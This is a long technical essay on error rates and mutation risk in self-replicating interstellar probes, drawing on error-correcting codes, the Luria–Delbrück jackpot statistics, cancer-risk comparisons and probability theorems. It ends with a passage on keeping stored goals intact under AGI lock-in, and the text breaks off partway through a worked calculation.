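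We can still estimate the rate roughly for probes. Suppose a probe's processor comes from a population like Google's and needs an hour to copy the blueprint. The chip has a 10^-3 chance of being bad, and a bad chip has about an 8 × 10^-4 chance of making an error in that hour, so processors would spoil about 8 × 10^-7 of all copies. This is lower than the 10^-5 from the first example, and a reliable check would catch nearly all of these errors. But they would all come from the one probe in a thousand with a bad chip, and that probe might be running its checks on the same chip.

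Testing the processors before launch would leave many faults undetected. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 faulty graphics processors and report that standard tests miss more than 60% of such devices. When engineers reran the computation that had exposed a fault, the worst processor got it wrong every time and the least faulty about once in a hundred million attempts. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before the processors went into service, and 40% appeared around a year afterwards. ByteDance runs its processors very hard, and the manufacturer's analysis suggests that this wears them out. A probe that is powered down during its flight might avoid this wear, but it would still be exposed to radiation.

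These errors are also correlated. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in a graphics processor for more than three million hours of simulator time. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events changed only one bit, and the corrupted addresses followed a repeating pattern. A code that corrects one flipped bit per block would therefore do much worse against these errors than against independent flips.

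### Machine faults that copy themselves

A copy can inherit a fault even when its blueprint is perfect. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who calls this "physical mutation" and says a badly built robot arm might tend to build arms with the same defect. Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way without any change to the DNA. In his example, a robot arm fails to pick up one carbon atom while building another arm, and the missing atom causes the new arm to fail in the same way.

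Checking the blueprint won't catch a machine fault that copies itself, because the blueprint is correct. The total undetected error rate, u, is roughly the rate of undetected blueprint errors plus the rate of these undetected machine faults. If the first is 5 × 10^-25 and the second is 10^-9, then u is about 10^-9, and a longer checksum would barely change it.

Nobody has measured the machine's share. It should be much smaller than the overall rate of manufacturing faults, since the faulty part must still work and must also reproduce that particular fault. A bent drill, for example, makes bad holes but doesn't usually make more bent drills. Yudkowsky also doubts that these faults would contribute much to evolution. If a device that copies itself in 1,000 seconds had one atom fewer to attach, it might finish in 999.99999 seconds, a selective advantage of only 10^-8. But his example is a machine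 built atom by atom. A worn gauge or a contaminated furnace could make a bigger difference in a probe made of larger parts.

Faults of this kind can also build up gradually. Suppose a tool is off by an amount x, its offspring's tool inherits a fraction r of that error, and each round of manufacture adds a fresh error e:

next x = r × x + e

If r is one half, the error settles at 2e. If r is 1, it grows by e every generation, and if r is above 1, it grows faster and faster. Living cells face a similar problem because ribosomes, which make proteins, are themselves partly protein. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, describes models from the 1970s with two possible outcomes. If accuracy is below a critical level, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until protein production collapses in an error catastrophe. If accuracy is above that level, as it normally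 is in healthy cells, the error rate settles at a steady level.

### Kowald's failing probes

Kowald thinks that real probes would be below the threshold. His toy model gives each probe a functional status S, which starts at 1 and falls by 5% with every copying, so that after n generations

S = 0.95^n

A probe takes 425 / (S − 0.1) years to replicate. That is 500 years for the first generation and about 91,000 for the forty-fourth. In the forty-fifth generation, S drops below 0.1 and replication stops. Kowald's probes fly five light-years at a time, so they never get more than 225 light-years from home. Flying at a hundredth of light speed and stopping to replicate, they take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100.

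Forty-five generations would produce enough probes, since thirty-eight doublings give one for every star in the galaxy. Kowald's probes fail to cross the galaxy because their hops are short. At five light-years per hop, the crossing takes about 20,000 generations, and with the same cut-off the loss per copying would have to be below about one part in 8,700.

The 5% and 10% are assumed values, and Kowald doesn't claim to have measured them. In the model, each probe starts from its parent's condition and loses a little more. No inspection rejects bad parts, and nothing restores parts to the blueprint's specifications. Under those rules any loss is eventually fatal, because 0.95^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and so does the nth power of any other positive number below 1.

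Kowald raises this objection himself. He agrees that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, as cells do, but he thinks they would have no reason to. Even people who had abolished ageing would live for perhaps a few thousand years, so they would want results from nearby stars soon. Quality control takes time and equipment, and the fastest-replicating probe would be too inaccurate to last. This argument might explain some missing probes, but it concerns what designers want, not how low u could go. Designers who worried about mutant probes, as Sagan and Newman did, would have a strong reason to spend time and equipment on accuracy.

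Ellery's error-correcting codes don't address Kowald's argument either, because the decay in this model happens "without a single bit being changed". Ellery's proposals for measurement and calibration are more relevant. A convincing reply would have to show that r stays below 1 for every part that helps to make its own successor. One way to keep r below 1 is to check tools against something the probe doesn't inherit. For example, the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom is the same at every star, so a probe that calibrates its rulers against it can keep errors in length from building up over generations. The instruments used for the comparison must also be free of the fault they are meant to detect.

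The probe has to make those instruments too, and *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) explains why that is difficult. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a replicating system could make 90% to 96% of its own components. Marinko says the rest are the hardest to make, and they include the semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors that a probe needs to inspect its own work. Furnaces raise a similar problem, because a furnace lining must be made at high temperature in a furnace. Marinko knows of no study that has worked out this process in detail for raw asteroid material.

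The parts also have to survive the trip. Marinko points out that there are almost no data on machines more than about fifty years old, while an interstellar flight may last tens of thousands of years. Radiation damages materials, metals slowly creep, and the repair systems age too. He doesn't think physics rules out a working probe. But until someone builds a machine that makes its own tools over many generations, any value for the machine's share of u is a guess.

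### Values of u for different designs

None of the values below is a direct measurement of u. Except where noted in the table, they assume a blueprint of 10^10 bits and independent errors, and they exclude machine faults.

| Design | u | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human DNA, one round of copying after repair | 0.26 to 0.95 | Calculated from measured error rates |
| p = 10^-9, no checks | More than 0.9999 | Calculated from a rate that space systems routinely achieve |
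| p = 10^-15, no checks | 10^-5 | Calculated from an assumed design target |
| The same, with a 10^15-bit blueprint | 0.63 | Calculated from the same target |
| p = 10^-6, majority vote of three copies | 0.03 | Calculated from a typical spacecraft rate |
| p = 10^-6, three copies that must all agree | 10^-8 | Calculated from a typical spacecraft rate |
| Processor faults only, one hour of copying, no checks | 8 × 10^-7 | Calculated from measured chip faults and an assumed copying time |
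| p = 10^-15 with a sound 64-bit check | 5 × 10^-25 | Calculated from an assumed design target |
| The same, plus one self-copying machine fault in 10^9 copies | 10^-9 | Assumed |
| Kowald's model | 1, since every copy is worse than its parent | Assumed |

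## Multiplying copies by error rates

The number of errors a mission can expect is the copy count times the residual error rate:

expected errors = N × u

The expected number of errors, Nu, can be less than one. If Nu is 0.01 and a hundred civilisations each fly the same mission, they can expect one error in total.

### The chance of at least one error

A single copy escapes undetected error with probability 1 − u. If errors strike independently, all N copies escape with probability (1 − u)^N, so the chance that at least one copy is wrong is

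1 − (1 − u)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nu)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − u is almost exactly −u when u is small. N and u appear only as a product, so a mission with ten times as many copies and a tenth the error rate has the same risk.

When Nu is well below 1, the chance of an error is almost equal to Nu, so an Nu of 0.01 means a 1% chance. The chance is 63% when Nu is 1 and 95% when it is 3. When Nu is 10, only about one mission in 22,000 has no errors.

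The break therefore comes at u = 1/N, which is 10^-11 for 10^11 copies. The risk rises from 1% at u = 10^-13 to near certainty at u = 10^-10. This band is narrow compared with the calculated error rates of possible designs, which run from nearly 1 down to 5 × 10^-25. Most designs fall clearly on one side of the break, so even a rough estimate of u is often good enough.

The expected number of errors is Nu whether or not they are independent, but the chance of at least one error depends on whether they are. Suppose errors come in batches of a thousand because a bad chip spoils every copy it helps to make. The expected number of errors is still Nu, but the expected number of batches is Nu/1000, so the chance of at least one error falls to 1 − e^(−Nu/1000).

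Biologists have used the same formula to measure mutation rates since *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) applied it to bacteria attacked by a virus. In one experiment, Luria and Delbrück grew 87 small cultures to about 2.4 × 10^8 bacteria each, then spread each culture on a plate covered with the virus. Only bacteria with a heritable resistance survived to form colonies. One-third of the cultures, 29 in all, produced no colonies. Since e^(−1.1) is about one-third, the cultures must have had an average of 1.1 mutations to resistance each. That is about 5 × 10^-9 per new bacterium, close to 1/N for cultures of that size.

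### Four copy counts and four error rates

The table shows the expected number of errors, Nu, for missions of very different sizes. The last two missions turn a planet in each of 10^21 systems into replicators.

| Copies made | u = 10^-9 | u = 10^-20 | u = 10^-50 | u = 10^-77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 (one galaxy) | 100 | 10^-9 | 10^-39 | 10^-66 |
| 10^21 (reachable universe) | 10^12 | 10 | 10^-29 | 10^-56 |
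| 10^46 (30-gram replicators) | 10^37 | 10^26 | 10^-4 | 10^-31 |
| 10^62 (molecular assemblers) | 10^53 | 10^42 | 10^12 | 10^-15 |

In eight of the sixteen cases an error is practically certain, and in the other eight it is very unlikely. The lowest expected number of errors in the first group is ten, which leaves one chance in 22,000 of having none. The highest in the second group is 0.0001.

Whether an error rate is low enough for a mission depends on how many copies the mission makes. At u = 10^-20, the expected number of errors is one across a billion separate galactic missions, but ten in a single mission to the reachable universe. With molecular assemblers, it would be 10^42 errors.

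The tiny error rates in the last three columns are roughly what checks of 66, 166 and 256 bits would let through if every copy checked were randomly corrupted. Computers already use a 256-bit check, SHA-256, to confirm that downloaded files are intact.

### What safety costs

Suppose a designer wants the expected number of errors in the whole mission to be no more than one in a million. A b-bit check passes a randomly corrupted copy with probability 2^-b. In the worst case every copy is corrupted before the check, and the requirement is

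N × 2^-b ≤ 10^-6, or b ≥ log2(N) + 20 (approximately)

Each extra bit in the check halves the number of bad copies that get through, which offsets one doubling of the population. Populating a galaxy takes about 37 doublings, which require about 37 bits. The safety margin of a million requires another 20, so the check needs about 57 bits.

The designer could instead rely on spare blueprints that must all agree. The last column of the next table gives the number of blueprints needed if each has 10^10 bits and each bit is independently wrong with probability 10^-6.

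| Copies made | Check length | Blueprints that must all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 57 bits | 5 |
| 10^21 | 90 bits | 7 |
| 10^46 | 173 bits | 11 |
| 10^62 | 226 bits | 13 |

The length of the check and the number of spare blueprints both grow with the logarithm of N. From the first row to the last, N grows by a factor of 10^51, while the check grows by 169 bits, or about 21 bytes. Spare blueprints take up far more memory, at over a gigabyte each, but they let the probe repair damage that a check can only detect. Even 10^105 copies, the most physically possible for a brain-sized blueprint in the history of the observable universe, would need a check of only 369 bits.

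The worst case, in which every copy is corrupted, is deliberately pessimistic, because the check would reject nearly all the copies and the mission would hardly get started. If only one copy in 100,000 is wrong before checking, a 40-bit check is enough for a galaxy. Rejected copies mean more attempts, so N in the formula should be the number of attempts, but making every copy twice would require only one more bit.

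This is a serious problem for anyone who argues from the number of copies alone. Benford and the Nadjs may be right that no copying process is perfect, but if the errors are in the blueprint, they need to explain why the designer couldn't add another 21 bytes.

The trouble may instead come from machine faults that copy themselves, which a longer checksum doesn't prevent. If these faults occur once in 10^9 copies, a galactic mission can expect 100 of them. To meet the one-in-a-million standard, their rate would have to be below 10^-17 per copy for one galaxy and below 10^-68 for 10^62 assemblers. Nobody has shown that the effort of inspecting machinery grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines.

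Testing can't establish that u is below 1/N either. To be 95% confident of that, an engineer would have to make about 3N copies, three times as many as the mission itself would make, without seeing a single error, because e^(−3) is about 5%.

### How many copies inherit an error

Nu is the number of separate errors. More than Nu probes will carry an error, because a faulty probe passes its error on to its descendants.

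Suppose the population doubles g times, with every probe making one offspring each time and staying in service. By the end there are N = 2^g probes. Doubling number i produces 2^(i−1) new copies, and an error in one of them ends up in 2^(g−i) probes, counting the copy itself. The expected number of affected probes from that doubling is

u × 2^(i−1) × 2^(g−i) = uN/2

The i has cancelled out. Early doublings produce few errors with many descendants, late ones produce many errors with few, and each doubling contributes the same amount on average. Adding up all g of them gives

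expected affected copies ≈ uNg/2

This assumes that the error doesn't affect how fast its carriers reproduce. It also counts every error, including those that don't change how a probe behaves.

Thirty-seven doublings produce 1.4 × 10^11 probes. At u = 10^-9, the expected totals are about 137 separate errors and about 2,540 affected probes, or nearly nineteen probes per error.

The average is misleading because rare early errors dominate it. The first copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, but if it is, half the population, about 69 billion probes, will inherit the error. The first copy therefore contributes 69 to the average. The last doubling also contributes 69, through 69 separate errors that affect one probe each. Errors in the first twenty doublings account for more than half of the average, yet only about one mission in a thousand has such an error.

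In a typical mission, the first error comes around the thirtieth doubling, when the number of copies reaches a billion, and about 128 probes end up carrying it. Luria and Delbrück recommended leaving out the early generations, in which an error is unlikely. Doing so here leaves seven doublings and gives a more realistic figure of about 480 affected probes. More than nine missions in ten would finish below the average of 2,540.

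Luria and Delbrück compared this to a fair slot machine, which usually pays back less than the player puts in and occasionally pays a jackpot. They wanted to know whether the virus made a few bacteria resistant or whether those bacteria had mutated beforehand. If the virus caused the resistance, every bacterium would have the same small chance of becoming resistant, and similar cultures would have similar numbers of survivors. If the mutations came first, a culture with an early mutation would have far more survivors than the rest.

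The 87 cultures had an average of 28.6 resistant bacteria each, but 58 of them had five or fewer. Four had more than 200, and those four accounted for at least 800 of the roughly 2,500 survivors. The variance was over 200 times larger than it would have been if the virus had caused the resistance. The mutations had therefore occurred before the bacteria were exposed to the virus, and the cultures with hundreds of survivors were the jackpots.

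A probe designer could use this pattern by inspecting every probe made in the first twenty doublings. There would be only about a million of them, mostly close to home if the hops are short. If the inspections caught every error, the average number of affected probes would fall from 2,540 to about 1,170. The expected number of separate errors would barely change, since nearly all of them happen later.

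### When only the edge is growing

For any pattern of spread, the expected number of affected probes is roughly Nu times the average lineage depth, because each copying in a probe's ancestry adds about u to its chance of carrying an error. After 37 doublings the average depth is 18.5, which gives the formula above. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, almost no probe is more than three copyings from the original, so each error affects at most about three probes on average. If probes hop only ten light-years at a time, the depth is of order 10^4, so the hundred or so errors in a galaxy would affect roughly a million probes.

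Fusco, Gralka and colleagues (2016), in *Excess of mutational jackpot events in expanding populations*, found a similar effect in bacteria. They grew *E. coli* in well-mixed liquid, where all the cells can keep dividing, and in colonies on a plate, where growth is mostly at the edge. The populations reached similar sizes and so should have had similar numbers of mutations, but the colonies had about ten times as many mutant families that made up at least 1% of the population.

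The difference arises because a mutant at the edge of a colony can keep dividing into empty space, and its descendants may fill a wedge of the colony. If it loses its place at the edge, other cells surround it and its family stops growing. Fusco and colleagues calculate that the average number of mutants grows in proportion to uN^(3/2) in a flat colony, compared with uN log2(N) in a well-mixed population. As in the older experiment, very rare, very large families dominate the average.

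A wave of probes making short hops across the galaxy's disc resembles the colony, since an error at the front can pass to every probe in the territory beyond it. Even a late error can therefore be a jackpot if it happens in the right place. The resemblance is weaker for errors that slow a probe down, because ordinary cells in the colonies soon overtook any mutant that grew more slowly.

### Wiley's comparison with cancer

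Wiley claims that the risk to a galactic mission is only about 1/100,000 of one person's cancer risk, because the mission makes 10^11 probes, while a human life involves about 10^16 cell divisions.

His figure for cell divisions came from a 1978 source, but a more recent estimate supports it. The University of Virginia School of Medicine's *The Distribution of Cellular Turnover in the Human Body* (2021) summarises a review by Israeli researchers who estimate that about 330 billion cells turn over every day. Over eighty years, that comes to 9.6 × 10^15 cells.

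Wiley didn't give a figure for a person's risk of cancer. The American Cancer Society's *Lifetime Probability of Developing (2019, 2021-2022) or Dying (2021-2023) from Cancer, US* (2026) puts the lifetime risk at 39.2% for American men and 38.7% for women, excluding the most common skin cancers. If 1 − e^(−m) is 0.39, where m is the expected number of cancers per person, then m is about 0.49. Dividing m by 10^16 cell divisions gives about 5 × 10^-17 cancers per division.

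For one galaxy of 10^11 probes, the expected number of cancerous probes is 5 × 10^-6. This agrees with Wiley's conclusion and is reassuring for a mission of that size. For 10^21 systems, the same rate gives 50,000. The expected number reaches one at about 2 × 10^16 copies, which is one divided by the risk per division. One of Kipping's slow waves, with about 10^16 copies, would have roughly the same 39% risk of cancer as an American.

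Other measures of cancer risk change these numbers only a little. The American Cancer Society (2026) estimates that about one person in five worldwide develops cancer. In the United States, about 17% of people die of it, and death may be a better parallel for a probe that nobody can stop. Either figure gives a risk of about 2 × 10^-17 per division, or some 20,000 cases in 10^21 systems.

Wiley's argument holds for the mission he had in mind but not for a much larger one. To bring the risk for 10^21 systems down to his figure for one galaxy, engineers would need an error rate ten billion times lower than that of human cells. For errors in the blueprint, this requires 34 more bits in the check.

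### Is a probe like a cell?

In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013), Nicholson and Forgan call Wiley's comparison incorrect. They say a probe is likely to have many parts that are each comparable to a cell, as well as complex software, so one probe should count for much more than one cell division. They still agree with him that the danger of mutation is not enough to stop every civilisation from building probes. In their simulation, they avoid the issue by assuming that no copy ever contains a mistake.

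They don't say how much difference the extra parts would make. As a rough estimate, if a probe has c parts and copying each one carries the same cancer risk as a cell division, the expected number of cases in a galaxy is 5 × 10^-6 × c, which reaches 1 when c is 200,000.

A large machine could easily have 200,000 parts, but most of them shouldn't count, because a valve or a transistor doesn't contain the whole design and pass it on, as nearly every dividing cell in the body does with the genome. The parts that count are those whose faults the next generation can inherit, such as tools that make their own replacements. If a 500-ton probe consisted entirely of 30-gram replicators, it would have about 17 million of them, and a galactic mission could expect about 80 cases. But N should already include those units, since each is a replicator. For hardware, the objection mostly shows why replication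 events need to be counted properly.

The point about software is stronger. Wiley wants probes as intelligent as people, and such a probe might need a blueprint of 10^15 bits, about 170,000 times as many as the human genome contains. If the risk grew in proportion to the length of the blueprint, the expected number of cases in one galaxy would rise from 5 × 10^-6 to about 0.8, eliminating nearly all of Wiley's safety margin. Much of a mind could probably change without making the probe dangerous, so this estimate may well be too high.

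### Why the risk per division is not a constant

Some of the 10^16 cell divisions in a human life are more dangerous than others. Blood cells and the cells lining the gut turn over fastest, and many are gone before a mutation could do much harm. Tomasetti and Vogelstein compared 31 types of cancer and found that a tissue's cancer risk was strongly correlated with the number of divisions of its stem cells, the long-lived cells that keep producing new ones. *Lack of Correlation between Stem-Cell Proliferation and Radiation- or Smoking-Associated Cancer Risk*, which re-examines the question, gives their correlation as 0.80.

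A probe that founds a long line of descendants is more like a stem cell than a blood cell. If, for illustration, only one cell division in a hundred matters for cancer, the risk per relevant division is 5 × 10^-15 and the galactic figure rises to 5 × 10^-4, which is still small but a hundred times Wiley's estimate.

Cancer also usually needs several mutations in the same line of cells. *A simple algebraic cancer equation* takes the chance of a mutation in a particular gene as 10^-6 per division and assumes that six such genes must fail. The chance that all six fail in a single division is 10^-36. After d divisions in one line it is about

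(d × 10^-6)^6

as long as d is well below a million. A line that is a hundred times longer is therefore 10^12 times as likely to have all six mutations. The total number of divisions matters much less than how many of them are in the same line.

This could make probes much safer than Wiley suggested. If a probe had six independent safeguards, each failing as often as one of these genes, the expected number of probes with all six broken would be less than 10^-15 after the galactic mission's 37 doublings. It would still be below 0.001 after 70 doublings, enough for 10^21 systems. But with only one safeguard, the expected number of failures in the galactic mission could be 100,000.

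Nobody knows how many safeguards a real probe would have, and biology gives no fixed number either. *A mathematical model for cancer risk and accumulation of mutations* says that the classic estimate was six or seven successive mutations, but that some tumours have fewer and that a single mutation could explain the risk of chronic myeloid leukaemia. Sagan and Newman's runaway probe might likewise result from one broken limit on reproduction.

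Differences between species are another reason not to treat 5 × 10^-17 as a law of nature. If every cell division carried the same risk, large, long-lived animals should get much more cancer than small ones. *Peto's Paradox* describes a 2015 comparison of zoo records for 36 mammal species, which found no such increase and some sign that larger, long-lived species get less cancer. Their risk per division must therefore be lower. Natural selection seems to have given animals with more cell divisions better protection, but only over a very long time, as animals with too little protection died. The designer of a 10^21-copy mission would have to get the protection right before launch.

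## Whether a nonzero rate makes an error certain

Benford and the Nadjs argued in 1982 that probes must eventually go wrong because no copying process is perfect. Probability theory gives the best support for this claim. If each copy independently has the same chance u of containing an error, the chance that n copies are all error-free is (1 − u)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. With u = 10^-20, this chance is 37% after 10^20 copies and about 4 × 10^-44 after 10^22. With a smaller nonzero u, it takes more copies for the chance to fall this low.

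Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, applies the same reasoning to anything that has to last, from a computer file to a civilisation. If its chance of getting through each year is constant and below 1, its chance of lasting forever is exactly zero. The mathematics is correct, but it has three premises:

- The number of copies grows without limit.
- The error rate does not fall.
- Errors are independent of one another.

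Independence matters because errors could in principle occur in every copy or in none, and the chance of no error would then stay at 1 − u however many copies the probes made. Shared faults do more harm by defeating safeguards. Even if errors are independent, the argument for certainty fails if either of the other two premises is false.

### When the number of copies has a ceiling

In the best-known version of the argument, a monkey that hits typewriter keys at random forever is certain to produce the works of Shakespeare. In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, Woodcock and Falletta (2024) calculated what would happen in a limited time. They assumed 200,000 chimpanzees, roughly the number alive today, each pressing one of 30 keys every second until the heat death of the universe in 10^100 years. They kept the assumptions that the rate is constant and the attempts are independent,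 and changed only the number of attempts, from infinite to finite.

With unlimited typing, monkeys hitting keys at random would be certain to produce Shakespeare's works, because the chance is not zero. Woodcock and Falletta call this conclusion misleading in a finite universe. They estimate that one chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing "bananas" in its lifetime. The chance that any chimpanzee ever types the children's book *Curious George*, which has about 1,800 words, is about 6 × 10^-15043. For Shakespeare's works, the exponent is about minus seven million.

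A limit on the number of attempts doesn't always keep an unlikely event from becoming almost certain. They also calculated the odds for the sentence "I chimp, therefore I am". The chance that at least one chimpanzee now alive types it in its lifetime is about 2 × 10^-20, but if the typing continues until the end of the universe, the sentence is practically certain to appear. The result depends on how the limit compares with the rate. For probes, an error goes from unlikely to likely around u = 1/N, where u is the error rate per copy and N is the total number of copies.

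The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (Boole's inequality). So the chance of at least one error in N copies is at most Nu, even if the errors are correlated, provided that u is the true rate.

Any nonzero error rate u makes an error nearly certain if the probes make enough copies, but for any given number of copies, a low enough nonzero u makes an error very unlikely. Anyone who says that a nonzero rate is enough is fixing the rate first and then letting the copies multiply. A designer starts instead from the largest number of copies the mission could make and chooses a rate to suit it.

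### When the error rate keeps falling

An error can be avoidable even if the copying never ends. Let u_n be the chance that copy number n is wrong, and add up these chances over all the copies. Two results named after the mathematicians Émile Borel and Francesco Paolo Cantelli describe what happens:

- If the sum is finite, then with probability 1 only a finite number of errors ever occur. The errors don't have to be independent.
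- If the sum is infinite and the errors are independent, then with probability 1 errors never stop occurring.

If the error rate stays constant, its sum over endless copying is infinite, because even 10^-50 added to itself forever passes any limit. The argument that an error is certain therefore holds under its own premises.

A finite number of errors could still be a thousand, but Boole's inequality again limits the chance of having any. Suppose the first copy has a one-in-two-million chance of being wrong, and each later copy has half the chance of the one before. Over an endless series of copies, these chances add up to one in a million, so the chance of any error never exceeds that, even though every copy has some chance of being wrong.

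The rate doesn't have to fall that fast. Eubanks gives an example in which the yearly risk is roughly proportional to 1/n^2 in year n. The total risk over an infinite future then equals 1.64 years of risk at the first year's level. He calls this number the "years at risk". If the risk falls more slowly, as 1/n^(1+ε) with a small ε, the years at risk are still finite, but they come to at least 1/ε, which can be very large.

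An error can still be certain even if the rate approaches zero. If the chance of an error in copy n is 10^-9/n, the expected number of errors grows roughly as 10^-9 times the natural logarithm of n. This has no upper limit, so the infinite-time argument is right here too, and an error is eventually certain. But the expected number reaches one only after about 10^434,000,000 copies. At 10^105 copies, the ceiling for a brain-sized blueprint, it would be about 2 × 10^-7, so the argument would make no difference to any real mission.

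### A check that grows with the number of copies

A designer can produce a falling error rate by lengthening the check as the copies multiply. Suppose copy number n has to pass a check of a × log2(n) bits, and take the worst case, in which something has randomly corrupted every copy beforehand. The chance that copy n gets through is

2^(−a × log2(n)) = n^−a

The sum of these chances is finite for any value of a above 1, because the check then improves faster than the population grows. Each doubling of the population makes twice as many copies as the one before. If a is 1, each copy has half the chance of getting through that copies had in the previous doubling, so every doubling adds the same risk and the sum is infinite. If a is 2, each copy has a quarter of the chance, so every doubling adds half as much risk as the last and the sum is finite.

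This formula gives the first copy no check, so the designer also needs to add a fixed number of bits. With a = 1.1 and 24 extra bits, the total risk over an unlimited number of copies is about six in ten million. The table compares this check with the fixed-length checks worked out earlier, which allow a risk of one in a million.

| Copy number | Growing check, with no limit on copies | Fixed check, if copying stops there |
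|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 65 bits | 57 bits |
| 10^21 | 101 bits | 90 bits |
| 10^46 | 193 bits | 173 bits |
| 10^62 | 251 bits | 226 bits |
| 10^105 | 408 bits | 369 bits |

Protection against an endless series of copies therefore costs at most 39 bits more than protection against the finite ones in the table.

A probe can't count the copies across a galaxy, but it can record how many generations separate it from the first probe. If each probe makes two copies, generation d has at most 2^d probes, so an error check that grows by two bits per generation more than keeps pace with their number. After 10^4 generations of short hops, the check would take up about 2.5 kilobytes, which is tiny beside a blueprint of over a gigabyte.

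Each probe has to compute the extra check bits itself, and a fault during that computation could give a bad copy a matching check. Also, if machine faults that copy themselves occur at a steady rate of 10^-9 per copy, their probabilities sum to infinity however rare blueprint errors become. To use the Borel–Cantelli result for the whole probe, a designer would also have to make the machinery more reliable with every generation, and nobody has described how to do that.

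### Keeping one good copy forever

Armstrong and Sandberg, whose figures for intergalactic travel gave the larger copy counts, had earlier applied the same mathematics to a related problem. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) examines whether an entity that can always die by accident could survive forever by keeping spare copies of itself.

Let µ be the chance that an accident destroys a given copy in one period. If the copies' fates are independent, the chance of losing all N in the same period is µ^N. Otherwise the owner replaces the lost copies from the survivors, which Sandberg and Armstrong assume takes much less time than the usual gap between losses. If N(t) is the number of copies in period t, the chance of surviving forever is the product of

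1 − µ^N(t)

over all periods. With a constant number of copies, the product is zero. Adding copies can make it positive, and Eubanks had already shown that one more per year is enough. In his example, each hard drive has a 50% chance of failing every year. An owner who starts with one and adds another every year has about a 29% chance of keeping the data forever.

Sandberg and Armstrong prove that much slower growth will do. They let the number of copies grow as the logarithm of t to some base a. The chance of losing everything in period t is then

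µ^(log_a t) = t^(log_a µ)

If a is greater than 1 but less than 1/µ, the exponent on the right is below −1, so the chances have a finite sum and the probability of surviving forever is positive. If a is greater than 1/µ, the sum is infinite and the last copy is certain to disappear eventually.

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of destruction per year. The owner starts with one copy and adds another each time the elapsed time grows tenfold. There are seven copies after a million years and ten after a billion, and the chance of never losing every copy is about 90%. Nearly all the risk comes in the first nine years, when there is only one copy. But if the owner adds a copy only each time the elapsed time grows a thousandfold, the risk increases from one stage to the next and total loss is certain.

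The owner needs even fewer copies if the risk to each one falls over time. If it falls as 1/t, a single copy is certain to be lost eventually, but two have a chance of lasting forever, because the risk of losing both falls as 1/t^2.

Sandberg and Armstrong don't claim that this would work in practice for unlimited time. They expect dangers that affect all the copies at once to outweigh independent failures of single copies, and they note that matter may not stay stable enough to hold information. Eubanks, using the example of a giant comet, likewise points out that any constant yearly chance of destroying the whole population brings the probability of surviving forever back to zero.

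Their result also can't be applied directly to a population of probes. It gives the chance of keeping at least one good copy, whereas Benford worried about making even one bad copy. If ten copies each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is 10^-20, but the chance that at least one is wrong is nearly 10%. Because adding copies lowers the first probability and raises the second, a civilisation that scattered probes across a galaxy could be almost certain both that its original blueprint would survive somewhere and that some probes carried altered ones.

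The theorem is more useful inside a single probe. If its spare blueprints must all agree, the probe needs only one good copy of each bit, and with a 10^-6 chance of error per bit, each extra spare cuts the error rate by a factor of a million. If the designers add a spare each time the number of probes grows by a factor of 100,000, each stage adds a tenth as many expected errors as the one before, so the expected total is finite. If they wait for a millionfold increase, each stage adds the same number and the expected total is infinite.

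### "Absolutely zero"

People who discuss replicators informally often move between the two extremes. In one online discussion, a writer proposed that replicating patterns tend to keep a significant mutation rate even where near-perfect copying is possible. A commenter objected that error-correcting codes avoid this problem. He said that if a message is stored at twice its original length, any undamaged half is enough to recover the whole message, so there would probably be no errors before the end of the universe.

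The writer replied that a very small, nonzero chance of mutation would probably be enough, but then conceded that error-correcting codes make the chance "absolutely zero".

Both claims in that reply are too strong. A very small chance is enough only if there are enough copies, and mutation rates can't begin to rise until there is a mutation.

No code of finite length reduces the chance of error to zero. The commenter's example works when the probe knows which parts of the message are missing. If some parts are wrong but look normal, a code such as Reed–Solomon can repair only half as many, or about a quarter of the message in this case. Heavier damage can exceed what the code can repair, and very rarely it will turn one valid message into another that passes every test. A 408-bit check leaves about a 10^-123 chance of this. The mathematics supports the commenter's actual claim, that there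 would probably be no errors.

If the figure is right, the difference between zero and 10^-123 has no practical importance. But a designer still has to ask how many copies there will be and whether the code's assumptions hold, and the phrase "absolutely zero" suggests that these questions are unnecessary.

### Storing a blueprint for a billion years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make a more careful case in *AGI and Lock-In*. They ask whether an institution run by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well as a person, could stay faithful to fixed goals for millions or even trillions of years. They argue in part that digital error correction would make errors in the stored goals extremely unlikely "even across millions or billions of years".

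Section 4.2 of the full document, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), gives the reasons. Like Ellery and Eiben, it points out that error rates fall exponentially as redundancy grows. For long messages, codes more efficient than simple repetition can make the chance of error arbitrarily small while lengthening the message by only a modest constant factor.

Computation needs protection too, because errors can build up over many steps. The simplest method is to run each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common answer. A job with w steps then needs hardware in proportion to log(w) to keep the overall error rate constant, so the total work grows as w × log(w). This result goes back to von Neumann's 1950s work on reliable computing with unreliable parts. *AGI and Lock-in* also states that the method assumes digital data and reasonably independent errors. Independence is a fair assumption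 for small hardware faults but not for a meteor that hits the whole computer.

A reader, trammell, wasn't convinced that this made the claim obvious. He accepted that a small increase in length could make errors very rare, but pointed out that, whatever the increase, an error becomes likely over a long enough period. He asked how much longer a petabyte of data would have to be made to keep the chance of any error below 1% over a billion years.

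Finnveden replied a month later with a calculation. He assumed that each bit has a 1.5 × 10^-11 chance of flipping per day, a figure for ordinary computer memory that he took from a question-and-answer website. The computer stores each bit several times and resets all the copies to the majority value once a day. Over a billion years:

- With one copy, a given bit has only a 0.4% chance of staying correct throughout.
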